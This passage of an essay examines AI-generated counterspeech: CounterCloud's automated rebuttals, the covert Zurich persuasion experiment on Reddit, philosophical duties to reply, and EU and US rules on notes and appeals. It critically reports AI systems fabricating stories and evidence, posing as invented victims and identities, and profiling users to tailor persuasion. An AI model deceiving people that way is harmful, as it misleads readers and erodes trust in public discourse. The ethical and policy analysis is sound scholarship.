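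The engineer set the program to answer Russian state media and support the United States, and let it run for three days without human involvement. It produced about 20 articles and 50 tweets a day for less than $400 a month, or under 20 cents per item. The engineer estimated that the output was convincing about 90% of the time. The site stayed behind a password and the program never sent the tweets, so the project did not show whether readers would believe the articles or tweets.

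CounterCloud meets part of the definition of AI counterspeech, because it rebutted particular articles and left them up. But it also made up stories and historical events, so some of its rebuttals were themselves disinformation. Russian propaganda deserves an answer, but inventing evidence to rebut it adds to the falsehoods that voters have to sort through.

Researchers from the University of Zurich went further and deceived real people. Over four months, their AI accounts posted 1,783 comments on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, according to The Decoder. Members of this forum state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, but the forum banned AI-generated comments.

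404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes accounts that claimed to be, among others, a male rape survivor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. A second model guessed some users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, so that the comments could appeal to them. Its instructions included the false statement that the users "have provided informed consent", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

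The researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosure would have made the study unworkable and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that they also argued their work could help communities defend themselves against malicious AI. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

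The argument that this research requires secrecy is weak. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds reduced its effect only slightly, which suggests that researchers can study AI persuasion openly. Secrecy also harmed people who had nothing to do with the covert study. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether community members would still trust that they were talking to people. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded* adds that volunteers still have to keep bots out.

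### Is there a duty to answer?

Philosophers usually defend counterspeech as a task for people, so they have had to explain who should do it. Howard argues that every citizen has a duty to do it, derived from the duty to rescue others from danger when the burden is reasonable. Howard is writing about speech that encourages criminal violence, but synthetic footage of an atrocity during a riot could have the same effect. By Howard's argument, a neighbour who knows that the shop in the video is still standing would then have a duty to speak up.

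The duty is to reply effectively, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Howard concludes that counterproductive replies are morally forbidden, since they endanger the people they are meant to protect. Drafting a reply with AI takes almost no effort, which weakens the excuse that answering takes too much time. But the field experiment on X found no good evidence that AI replies to hateful posts helped, so Howard's argument gives people little reason to send such replies in bulk.

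Howard also argues that a society can use both bans and more speech. A duty to answer a fake therefore does not mean that a platform should leave it up.

Relying on counterspeech also burdens the people under attack. AI can write replies for a woman depicted in a deepfake, but she still has to read the abuse and choose which posts to answer. The state could take over more of this work. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre argues that counterspeech can protect the dignity of the targets of hate speech better than bans can. Howard cites the paper as a qualified defence of counterspeech by the state.

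Lepoutre considers the objections that counterspeech blocks too little harmful speech and that it blocks too much speech. AI strengthens the second objection, because a person who answers a few posts a day is unlikely to drive anyone out of a discussion, but a program that answers every post on a subject might. Obermaier and colleagues similarly warn that AI could flood online spaces with automated responses.

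Counterspeech can also fail by repeating the falsehood it answers. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan has argued that some changes to a conversation are easier to make than to undo, and *Can 'More Speech' Counter Ignorant Speech?* extends this worry to ordinary falsehoods about policy. A thousand replies saying that an election has not been cancelled keep its cancellation under discussion. According to Fraser's *How to talk back*, Lepoutre thinks such failures can be fixed once we understand their causes. One remedy is to state the truth without repeating the lie, for example by posting that polls are open on Friday.

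Even accurate machine replies can crowd out citizens, because readers have limited attention. The rough figures for X suggest that other writers now publish fewer notes than before X's own program arrived. Machine replies also make the number of replies a less reliable sign of how many people disagree with a post. If one person's program posts 300 objections, readers may conclude that many people object when only one does.

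Citizens who reply on their own are outnumbered. A volunteer who spent ten minutes on each item would need almost 12 hours to answer one day's output from CounterCloud, and the operator could run more copies. Rieger and Haim also warn that AI-amplified hate can quickly overwhelm the people who reply to it. They prefer a model in which AI supplies facts and drafts while a person decides what to send. This keeps the number of replies closer to the number of people who care, but it reduces reach.

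Automating replies on a large scale is easier to justify when their value lies in the evidence they provide. The official polling date, for example, is equally good evidence whoever posts it. Replies meant to show solidarity or public disapproval should come from people, because their value depends on someone actually feeling that way.

### What the author of a post is owed

In the European Union, a person has more procedural rights when a platform removes their post than when someone rebuts it. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform must explain which rule or law the post broke and whether software was involved. Except on the smallest platforms, the person has at least six months to complain free of charge, and staff must supervise the review. The person can then go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding.

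| | Post removed in the EU | Post with a published note on X | Post that a chatbot calls false in a private chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the author find out? | Yes, the platform must normally tell them | Yes, the note is public | Usually not |
| Does the author get reasons? | Yes | Yes, the note and its source | No |
| Can the author contest it? | Yes, by complaint and then an outside body | Partly, by asking for more ratings | No |
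| Can others still see the post? | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of this difference is fair, because speakers should have a stronger right to a hearing when a remedy takes more away from them. An author whose post stays up can reply to a correction, and readers can compare the two, but an author whose post is removed cannot make their case in the same place.

A wrong rebuttal can do serious damage. If a note labels genuine footage of an attack as AI-generated, the witness who posted it loses credibility just when people need the evidence. A chatbot can make the same error in private conversations with thousands of users, and the witness may never know.

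Notes can also cost authors money. Musk announced in October 2023 that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn a share of advertising revenue. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons when they restrict payments, so an author in the EU who loses money because of a note may be entitled to an explanation from X in addition to the note's text.

In the United States, a platform's liability for a note may depend on who wrote it, because Section 230 covers only content from others. It would protect X from liability for a volunteer's note, but its protection is much less clear if X's own program wrote a false and defamatory note, even one that volunteers had approved. Platforms that replace volunteers with their own AI may therefore take on more legal responsibility for mistakes.

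### Terms both sides could accept

People who disagree about whether counterspeech can replace removal could still agree on rules for using AI to speak back. Rieger and Haim suggest starting with transparency and equal treatment of social groups, and adding stricter requirements where institutions can manage them. Under that approach, states and large platforms would have stricter duties than charities or campaign volunteers.

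Disclosure is the easiest rule to justify. Readers would learn that AI wrote a message and who is responsible for it, and nobody could attribute it to an invented journalist or victim. Disclosure may weaken the message, however. Rieger and Haim cite experiments by Wu and colleagues with 809 people, in which users were more willing to engage when they did not know that AI had written the counterspeech. But other experiments found that fact-checks still worked when people knew AI had helped. Even if disclosure does weaken the message, a government has a poor case for persuading its citizens by hiding its role.

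The stronger objection to disclosure rules concerns anonymity. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A law that required everyone who uses an AI writing tool to sign their name would threaten the same freedom. A rule requiring only the label "written by AI" would reveal much less. Since 2019, California has barred people from using undisclosed bots to mislead voters. States and platforms have no comparable claim to anonymity.

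Human approval would make someone answerable for each message, but it takes time, and a person who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely. Its effectiveness also depends on what the person checks. The Zurich researchers manually reviewed every comment for harm and still let through false claims of personal experience. Reviewers would need to confirm the source, the speaker's identity and the need for a reply. In Europe, approval can also reduce disclosure, because the AI Act's labelling duty for text does not apply after editorial review. States and platforms should therefore disclose their use of AI even when the law does not require it.

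A public log would let outsiders check for bias. A ministry or platform would record each AI-written message, the claim it answered, its source and any later correction, so journalists could see whether it answered only the government's critics. The main objection is privacy, because a state's list of citizens whose posts it has rebutted would look like a surveillance file. The log could leave out private chats and the names of private individuals, though researchers would then be less able to spot a program that singled out particular people. Publishing entries after a short delay would make it harder for people who spread fakes to learn how to avoid a reply.

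A post's author could appeal a rebuttal to a person who had not approved it. If the rebuttal was wrong, the correction would appear in the same place. Liars might file appeals to waste reviewers' time, but the number of appeals over notes looks manageable. X was publishing about 310 notes a day in the data that Laprevotte used. If every author appealed and each review took half an hour, X would need about 27 full-time reviewers, plus enough people to cover all the languages. There are far too many chatbot answers to review this way, so companies would have to let people report a recurring error and then correct it for everyone.

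Supporters of Community Notes may object that a paid reviewer would bring back the central arbiter the system was meant to avoid. X could instead send disputed notes to a new panel of raters with differing views, but that would take up more of the volunteers' scarce time. Appeals against a state's rebuttals should go to a reviewer outside the government, since a ministry should not judge complaints about its own claims. The rebuttal could stay up during the appeal with a notice that the person who made the original post disputes it. People who post fakes would also get this notice, which they do not deserve, but it would let a wrongly accused witness object publicly before the appeal is decided.
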